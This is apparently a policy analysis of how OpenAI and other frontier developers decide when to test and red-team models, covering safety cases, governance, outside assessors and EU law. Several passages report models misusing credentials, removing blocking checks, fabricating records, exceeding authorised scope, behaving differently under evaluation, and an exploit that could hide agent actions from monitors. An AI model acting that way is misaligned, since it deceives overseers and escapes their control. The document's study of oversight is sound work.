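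OpenAI published its proposal for safety cases on 28 September, during the halt. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries, and OpenAI wants to apply it to training runs as well.

For example, a developer might claim that a training run will not cause serious harm outside the research environment. It could support this by arguing that the isolation will hold, that monitors will detect any breach, and that staff will then stop the run in time. Red teamers could test the isolation by attacking it. Measuring the detection rate would test the claim about monitors, and timed drills would test the claim about staff. The events of 20 September would have counted against the claims about isolation and staff,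 but supported the claim about monitors. A safety case makes such weaknesses easier to find than a list of test scores does, because each result has to support a particular claim.

OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that developers can't predict. By November, OpenAI had agreed to show "safety case documentation" to one of its outside assessors, so it had evidently begun to produce some.

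OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes some of the evidence that such documents could use. During reinforcement learning, staff track how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour and use this to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. OpenAI also has automated auditors search for failures using a large amount of computing power. An auditor changes the task or the environment, observes the model's response and adapts its next attempt. Auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones. OpenAI plans to make this auditing a core part of its safety cases.

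Models may recognise that such tests are artificial and change their behaviour, which can distort results in either direction. Contrary to its expectations, OpenAI found that models that tend to reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable evaluations.

Under the arrangement OpenAI set out on 18 November, a model moves through research, internal deployment and external deployment, and must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each new stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It tests the isolation continuously by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break through the boundaries.

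Before employees can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily its reasoning can reveal misconduct. According to 日本時事新聞, some tests check for specific failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' coding work to see how the model tends to behave. OpenAI applies the same protections against cyber and biological misuse to staff as to the public. External release requires further evaluations, and OpenAI brings in outside testers for the most capable models.

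Some of these measures are firmer than others. The table covers the August, September and November posts, and its November wording follows the Japanese report.

| Measure | Date | How OpenAI words it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 August | "Required" |
| Stronger isolation when running code that a model wrote | 18 August | "Require" |
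| Alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing a concern | 18 August | "Aim" |
| Automated attacks on the research environment | 18 August | "Investing" |
| Safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues | 28 September | "Should be required" |
| Safety review before the next stage | 18 November | A condition of moving on |
| Alignment tests before staff use | 18 November | A condition of moving on |
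| Continuous red teaming of the isolation | 18 November | A current practice |
| SAG review of decisions at each stage | 18 November | Possible, but not automatic |

The safety reviews are the largest change from version 2. They require a decision before staff use a model, whereas the framework required safeguards only for some models. Red teaming of the research environment has also become more regular, but OpenAI describes it only as a current practice and could reduce it without breaking a published rule. OpenAI could easily make it a requirement, for example by requiring the safety case for each large run to include a recent red team result.

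Outsiders also can't easily confirm that the reviews happen as described. The newsletter writer Zvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of OpenAI's four new outside assessments will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a common trigger for testing across the industry. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, reported on 1 December that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed a set capability limit. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this.

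### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a release because of test results. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. ITPro gives the same reason.

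The case is good evidence that OpenAI will act on a bad result even when doing so delays a flagship product. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had released the original Astra and described it as its most aligned model to date. It then withheld a successor with nearly the same name because that model did badly on one aspect of alignment. A developer that relied on the original Astra's results would have missed the problem.

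The Preparedness Framework's mandatory test suite would probably have missed it too, because the suite measures only what a model can do. It would have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy for the same reason. Version 2's wording on incremental updates has the same weakness, since it refers only to unexpected increases in capability. The tests that mattered were the kind OpenAI needs to support its claims about misalignment. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models that are High in cybersecurity, but it leaves OpenAI to design the tests.

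It is less clear that a rule stopped the release. OpenAI has not published a limit on how often a model may exceed its scope, so the decision may have rested on its leaders' judgement, and other leaders might have accepted the same results. The decision also covered only the public release. A model that exceeds its authority also endangers the company's own systems, and shelving the product would not by itself stop employees from using the model.

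OpenAI has since published system cards for GPT-6.2, which it says cover evaluations of whether agents bypass explicit denials, attack infrastructure outside their task, or exceed their permissions in realistic work. These tests address the kind of failure that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. If OpenAI set a maximum failure rate for them before seeing a candidate's results, a model that exceeded it could not be released unless someone openly granted an exception. Without such a limit, OpenAI has to decide for each candidate how much misbehaviour to accept.

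## Who decides, who can overrule, and who checks

When no fixed limit settles whether a model is safe enough to release, the result depends on who decides. Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework gives that power to OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The SAG advises, and the board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

### From a recommendation to a release

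Suppose a new model scores just below the indicative thresholds in biology, and some members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) suspect that the tests underestimated its capabilities. The SAG can clear the model or ask for a Deep Dive, and its chair makes the final decision if one is needed. The SAG then sends its recommendation and reasons to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the recommendation and accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

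The leadership appoints the SAG's members to renewable one-year terms and chooses the chair. A member who keeps asking for expensive tests must therefore be reappointed by the person whose launches those tests delay. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This makes sense for choosing between two adequate tests, but it could discourage a long laboratory study whose value nobody can prove in advance.

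This matters most for Deep Dives, because version 2 gives only the SAG the job of requesting one. Experts test a model's capabilities under the framework only if the SAG asks them to and the leadership waits for the results, and neither step is mandatory. The arrangement is still better than letting the head of a product cancel a test, since more senior people make the decision and the board can reverse it.

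There are also good reasons to let one person decide. If an advisory group could block a release by failing to reach a view, it would have a veto without being accountable for using it. Letting one person decide can also favour caution, since a chief executive who learned overnight that a model might be dangerous could stop work without convening the group.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the leadership's decisions and require reports. The board may reverse a decision "where necessary" or mandate a different course, which presumably includes ordering an expert test. But OpenAI does not commit to telling the committee whenever the leadership rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice, or to holding a release while the committee reviews it. If the board acts after launch, it can withdraw a product but can't undo harm already done or recall published weights. A better rule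 would require written notice to the committee of every rejected recommendation, and a few days' delay before release.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected violations. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it doesn't have to include the SAG's recommendation, so the public might never learn if leadership overruled the SAG.

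The committee may have more authority than version 2 suggests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the company's nonprofit kept total control in one narrow area, safety and security decisions, through commitments that state attorneys general secured. The campaign counts among these the decisions about how to test and supervise an unreleased model, and how soon to resume training after the Hugging Face breach. Appendix B is narrower, because it has the SAG review deployments within the framework's scope. By the campaign's account, the nonprofit is accountable for decisions that the SAG might never have reviewed.

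OpenAI's leadership also has the final say on changes to the framework, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Leadership can therefore remove a testing rule it has to follow, subject to board oversight. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it, so it can keep that promise without changing anything.

### When a rival releases a model without safeguards

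The clause on rival releases already lets OpenAI relax its safeguards without changing the framework. OpenAI must first confirm that another developer has released a comparable model without such safeguards. It must then judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

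The argument for the clause rests on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. If attackers can get the same help from an unprotected model elsewhere, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will prevent few attacks but still hinder legitimate researchers. The argument holds only if the two models are close substitutes. High is a wide band, and OpenAI has used it for cyber models from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival's model at the bottom of the band would be a poor reason to relax the safeguards on an OpenAI model near the top.

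Critics objected as soon as OpenAI published the clause. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, who said the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom and showed that competitive pressure governs OpenAI's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. OpenAI says in the framework that staying more protective than the rival is meant to avoid such a race.

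That answer is only partly convincing. Suppose OpenAI requires its monitor to catch 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's catches 40%. OpenAI could lower its requirement to anything above 40% and still meet its duty to stay more protective. If the rival's figure fell to 20%, OpenAI's minimum would fall too. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one would set the minimum for all. Only the condition about overall risk would therefore prevent a large drop, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself.

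The clause leaves the automated capability suite in place but could change the result of a safeguard stress test. If OpenAI lowers the required success rate, a safeguard that failed last month can pass this month without any improvement.

OpenAI could also reach a similar result less openly. When the SAG decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other developers' models and public evidence about their protections. The passage that allows this does not require OpenAI to announce anything or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The three conditions would offer more protection if they applied whenever the SAG relied on another company's release to accept weaker safeguards.

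### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI can also avoid a requirement by reading it narrowly. Early in 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the framework requires at High cyber capability. OpenAI read the requirement as applying only if a model also has long-range autonomy. The dispute mattered legally because California law can hold a developer to its published framework.

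The disputed words come from a table in version 2. For models that reach High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment and doesn't mention autonomy. Autonomy appears in the next column, on risks, where OpenAI writes that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass its technical safeguards could compromise OpenAI's ability to control all other risks.

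The Midas Project's reading fits the table's wording better, since the table attaches no second condition to the safeguard. An appendix also supports this reading by listing the model's lack of autonomous capability as one of five claims OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. If models without that capability were exempt from the requirement, OpenAI would not need to make the claim. Under the framework, it seems OpenAI should present evidence of limited autonomy in a Safeguards Report, where the SAG can assess it.

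OpenAI's reading also has some support. The column heading for the safeguards includes the term "risk-specific", and the only risk in that row that clearly calls for protection against a misaligned model is the one involving autonomy. A separate table gives limited further support. In it, OpenAI lists a misalignment report as a potential response when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any tracked area. That entry would be partly redundant if High cyber capability alone triggered the same work, though it would still add something for models that are High only in biology or AI self-improvement.

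| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | High cyber capability and large-scale internal use | The same, plus long-range autonomy |
| What if the model has little autonomy? | OpenAI shows this in a Safeguards Report | The duty does not apply |
| What if nobody has tested its autonomy? | The duty still applies | Nothing establishes that the duty applies |

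The last row is the most important, because the mandatory suite need not include a test of autonomy. OpenAI can arrange such tests, and in November 2025 it described outside assessments of GPT-5 that included long-horizon autonomy, but it said they supplemented the evaluations it runs under the framework. On OpenAI's reading, then, whether a safeguard is required depends on the result of an optional test.

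GPT-5.3-Codex's Cyber Range results suggest that it could act over many steps, but it often gave up early in Irregular's tests. A Safeguards Report would have been a suitable place to weigh this mixed evidence, whichever side was right about the wording.

OpenAI does not appear to have replaced that wording since. It could settle this by stating whether autonomy is a condition and, if so, requiring a test for autonomy before any High cyber model goes into wide internal use.

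### The reported end of the preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. Senior staff in existing teams had reportedly taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market flotation, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

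OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson said the company had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. As Constantin points out, the division of responsibility among senior staff is not in dispute, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a separate team still exists.

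Specialists in each area may well produce better tests than a general team, but they may miss risks that fall between areas. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, models combined hacking ability with a failure to stay within their task. Jain or the SAG could bring the evidence together. But the SAG depends on staff to prepare its reports, and these may omit a problem that no subject leader considers their own.

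### Outside assessors

In the first version of the framework, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations and safeguards. Under version 2, the company decides whether to seek outside evaluation of either. It has still worked with outsiders, but it has often had some control over what they published.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing its gpt-oss models in 2025. METR (2025) acknowledges removing one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage discussed how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice to set clear criteria for its Preparedness thresholds, and compared a published paper with an earlier draft that OpenAI considered confidential. The edit did not change METR's conclusions, but it removed evidence about how OpenAI handled criticism of its rules. METR (2026) disclosed in its opening note that OpenAI's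 communications and legal team had to approve the post about METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring from the inside. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

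In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then published its priorities for assessors, along with principles that include time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed in September.

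| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers correct faults | Researchers based at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own tools |
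| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected tests and models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI |

This is a large increase in time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had a total of six days on site after the Hugging Face breach. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

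OpenAI still controls much of what the new assessors can see. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit Transluce, explains that OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

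Apollo Research can speak to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

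Some of these restrictions are reasonable, since the assessors will handle unreleased models and valuable code. Limiting their conversations with staff is harder to justify, because an employee may know about a failure that nobody thought to include in the agreed scope. Zvi also reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more cautious.

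The publication terms are better than those of the summer review in one respect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publicly explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the agreement. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

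Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. The second restriction is a serious gap, since most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach came from a model OpenAI had no plans to release. The SSC will receive the complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the SSC, or raise concerns with the SSC directly.

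None of the four appears to have the power to make OpenAI run a test or delay a release. They can do some testing themselves. Transluce can use its own tools on the models available to it, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. But an assessor who finds a serious problem has to persuade OpenAI's leadership or its board to act. The SSC is a plausible route, because it will see Transluce's unredacted findings and the board can reverse a release decision.

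Timing makes this harder, because a model could reach the public long before an assessor finishes examining it. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, and Apollo's project lasts four months, while OpenAI released Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within three weeks in September. Separating assessments from launches helps somewhat, because assessors are under less pressure to finish by a release date. METR did this when it reviewed several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But a periodic review can't replace a test that must come before release.

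OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment, of about eight weeks, in early 2027. According to Zvi, it would include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. That could help Transluce find out whether a worrying result leads OpenAI to test further or delay a launch, which none of the first four assessments is designed to examine.

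## When other developers' policies call for testing

OpenAI first decides whether its framework covers a release, then uses automated scores to help decide whether experts should examine the model. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI use some of the same conditions for testing and add several others.

Developers revise these policies often, and Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated 17 April, and xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (2026) is dated 30 June. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* appears to date from April, since Fortune (2026) reported on 8 April that Meta had evaluated its new model, Muse Spark, under an updated safety framework.

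### Growth in compute and elapsed time

Anthropic used to use numerical thresholds to decide when to run its full tests. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model qualified if it had at least four times the effective compute of that earlier model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Other models needed no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

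Anthropic measured effective compute by a model's performance on relevant tasks. A fourfold increase meant that the model performed as well as the earlier model would have if trained with four times the computing power. But Anthropic called the method an open research question, and planned to apply it during pretraining, the first stage of training. It had no metric for later improvements, so it measured those in months.

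The rule compared each new model with the last one tested in full, a useful fixed point that OpenAI's framework lacks. Suppose a company releases five updates, each with 1.35 times the effective compute of the model before it. No single update comes close to a fourfold increase, but the fifth has about 4.5 times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, so it would need a new assessment.

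Calendar rules are easy to check, but they don't account for how fast models are improving. Anthropic first set an interval of three months, then doubled it in October 2024 because, according to the policy's changelog, the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. A yearly assessment would be too slow on its own, since OpenAI's models went from below High in cybersecurity to Critical in about ten months, between November 2025 and September 2026.

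### What Anthropic put in place of its numbers

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. Each report describes the evaluations and safeguards for those models, and explains whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

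Anthropic thus still has a calendar rule, in another form, but no longer ties it to releases. A report can describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a model just after that date, about seven months could pass before a report covers it.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner in two cases. The first is when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish, and staff may be using the model throughout that time.

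The policy gives no figure for "significantly", so outsiders can't check the judgement as they could have checked a date. The point of comparison is also weaker than before, because an analysis in a system card counts as a public analysis. If Anthropic publishes one with each release, the baseline moves up each time. In the example of five small updates, none would need a separate analysis. Each system card would still contain some analysis, so the practical loss may be small.

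*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an appraisal by the research organisation GovAI, calls the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but says they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. That is a reasonable defence of dropping a compute measure that nobody knew how to calculate reliably, but a weaker defence of having no number at all, because Anthropic could have set a trigger using scores on tests it already runs.

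### New models and new versions

Google DeepMind has the clearest rule about new models. It conducts a "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of each new frontier model, to find out how close the model is to any of the company's capability thresholds. It defines a frontier model as one whose general abilities are near or above those of other Google models, and it counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run.

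Under this definition, the rules for later versions matter a lot, because a company can greatly improve a model after that run. After each round of further training, Google DeepMind staff compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, which prevents small updates from adding up unnoticed. They consider the new version's size, its performance on general benchmarks and similar information. The company requires another full assessment only if the new version is materially better and the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for considering the model safe. However, general benchmarks might not reveal a jump in a narrow skill such as laboratory troubleshooting. Light versions of the company's dangerous-capability tests would be more likely to reveal it, but they are optional at this stage.

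Google DeepMind can also skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the "appropriate governance function" accepts the risk. Under a literal reading of the policy, the public release that follows would no longer count as the model's first external deployment. The company presumably still intends to assess the model before that release, and could briefly say so in the policy.

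xAI makes evaluations a precondition for releasing its models to the public. Elsewhere in the same document, it lists the release of an updated model among the points at which it "may" run smaller evaluations. Since an updated model is also a public release, it is hard to tell whether testing it is compulsory.

### Early-warning scores

A developer that tests at intervals needs warning before a model becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical capability levels, to show when a model might reach those levels before the next assessment.

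How far the alert should sit below the dangerous level depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, scores rise by three points a month, and the developer tests every six months. An alert at 62 gives just enough warning. If progress doubles to six points a month, a model that scores 61 will trigger no alert but will pass 80 in a little over three months, well before the next test. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move the alert if its safety buffer becomes too small.

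It may also move an alert in the other direction. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with help from internal and external experts "as needed". If they find the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they can update the threshold and continue. Updating it is sensible if the original test was too easy, but this process also lets the people who received the warning decide it came too early. Asking an outside expert to agree to each change would make the alert more credible.

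For cyber, chemical and biological risks, Meta conducts red teaming exercises "once a model achieves certain levels of performance" in relevant skills. Of the four companies' conditions, this comes closest to making red teaming automatic rather than discretionary, although the passage doesn't give the levels. A model that underperforms on the first test may never be red teamed, a weakness common to any screening process.

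Meta chooses evaluations for a model by watching for skills that a dangerous task would require, rather than running a fixed set on every model. For example, it would typically test a model for cyber risks once the model can code to a certain standard. Meta's own models had probably met that condition by July 2026. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta acknowledges that, without safeguards, it could not rule out "high risk" capabilities in either cybersecurity or chemistry and biology.

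### Changes in access and tools

A model can become more dangerous without further training if its developer gives it new tools or gives users more control over it. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic noted that its safeguards might not pass red teaming if it published a model's weights or let untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation, because users could probably remove the protections. Neither condition for a separate analysis in version 3.4 mentions a change in access to an existing model.

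Under Meta's policy, the company publishes a new preparedness report, which describes its tests and safeguards, when added tools or new types of input materially increase a released model's dangerous capabilities. It also updates an existing report if a change, such as publishing the weights of a previously closed model, alters its earlier assessment of the risk.

Muse Spark Contemplating is a version of Meta's Muse Spark that uses several cooperating agents and reasons for longer. Meta ran a "targeted subset" of the original model's tests on it, prioritizing those most relevant to better reasoning, according to the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*. Repeating only some of the tests saves time, and Meta could build on its results for the original model. But it had to predict which risks the change would affect, and cooperating agents might also be better at something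 that has little to do with reasoning, such as running many small tasks at once.

Meta also has a rule for limited trials, in which a small share of users receive a new version before everyone else. If the version is likely to be more capable than earlier ones in an area of catastrophic risk, Meta makes a preliminary assessment before the trial starts.

xAI includes serious incidents among the events that may lead to new evaluations, along with changes in how it uses or integrates a model that materially increase risk. A test after an incident comes too late to prevent the first harm. It can still prevent a second one, and it doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the problem.

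### Who can call in experts

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to red team the safeguards on any model that needed its ASL-3 protections. These protections were for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The red teaming had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously harmful help. The policy did not specify how many hours of testing were needed, how much access the testers would have or what counted as a pass.

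In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" several ASL-3 protections, including red teaming. It adds that "specifics may change" as long as the measures stay at least as robust overall. This commits Anthropic to a continuing programme, but not to a new expert test for each release.

| Company and policy date | What starts an assessment | Is expert red teaming required? | Who decides |
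|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | Three to six months passing, or a model judged significantly more capable or risky | Part of a standing programme for safeguards; discretionary for capabilities | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind, 17 April 2026 | A new frontier model, a materially better version or an alert threshold | Discretionary | The "appropriate governance function", which can waive the assessment for low-risk releases |
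| Meta, about April 2026 | A new model, more compute, a risk threshold, new tools or wider access | Triggered by performance in cyber, chemistry and biology; outside experts are discretionary | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| xAI, 30 June 2026 | A year passing or a public release; smaller tests after updates, incidents or new integrations are optional | Discretionary, as additional evidence | xAI, on all the available evidence |

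Only Google DeepMind's policy has an explicit waiver, but the others hardly need one, because a company doesn't have to waive a test that it requires only "when appropriate". Google DeepMind also doesn't identify the people behind its governance function. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique in a newsletter on frontier risk, calls the section on governance thin and objects to the company's reliance on its own judgement.

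Anthropic has a check that would be useful at OpenAI. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can consider other developers' models without such approval.

### Grading the written policies

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' policies in their paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

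A low score partly reflects a standard that is demanding for AI companies, which have had only a few years to develop their methods. But the researchers also calculated that a company using the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a good deal by copying their competitors' best practices.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which is the study's most relevant result for red teaming. The study treats open-ended red teaming, in which testers search for dangers nobody has named in advance, as a way to find such risks. Conditions based on scores can't fill this gap. In its newer policy, Meta promises periodic workshops in which experts look for new threats, followed by new tests for any they find. These workshops are worthwhile, but they can't replace letting people explore the model itself, as GPT-4o's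 testers did.

Stelling and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. All four companies have since issued new policies, so the scores are out of date. The criticism still applies to much of the current wording, including xAI's optional evaluations and Google DeepMind's use of experts "as needed".

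The study grades companies' written policies, and their practice can be better or worse. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It also said some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The second problem was more serious because it could have made a model look safer than it was, and it is harder to detect than a missed deadline. Anthropic judged the risk of a large underestimate of capabilities to be low.

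In February 2026, Anthropic did more than its policy required. The version then in force called for a written case on misalignment risks once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. It said that ruling out the threshold was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for any future frontier model that was clearly more capable.

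## What laws and governments require

A developer can rewrite its own testing policy, but it can't rewrite a law. Governments have used or proposed four main ways to influence how companies test frontier models:

- a duty to test the model, which the European Union imposes;
- a duty to publish a safety policy and follow it, the main approach in California and New York;
- a duty to let outsiders audit the company, which two proposals in the US Congress would create;
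- voluntary testing by a government body, such as CAISI in the United States or AISI in Britain.

Of the three duties, only the duty to test guarantees that someone examines the model itself. A company could publish a policy that requires little red teaming, follow it, and pass an audit of its compliance.

### The European Union's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate every general-purpose model with "systemic risk", including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing, which in practice means red teaming. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

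The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what counts as a pass, and its recitals allow the testers to be staff or outsiders. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it meets Article 55.

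Signatories to the Code must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the EU market. Their evaluations must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, a requirement that most companies' own policies lack. The Code lists red teaming as one of several acceptable methods, along with benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. During development, companies run lighter tests at points they choose, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount.

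The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless the company searched early and still found no qualified evaluator, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Outside testing is therefore the default under the Code, while under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework the company needs a reason to do it.

To use the "similarly safe or safer" exemption, a company must compare the new model with a reference model, separately for each risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in its design or safeguards that would increase the risk. The reference model must have undergone the full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published. This limits the drift that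 repeated small updates can cause.

The exemption is stricter than the Preparedness Framework's footnote on derived models, because a company has to run some benchmarks before claiming it. But lightweight benchmarks miss the same problems as any other automated screen.

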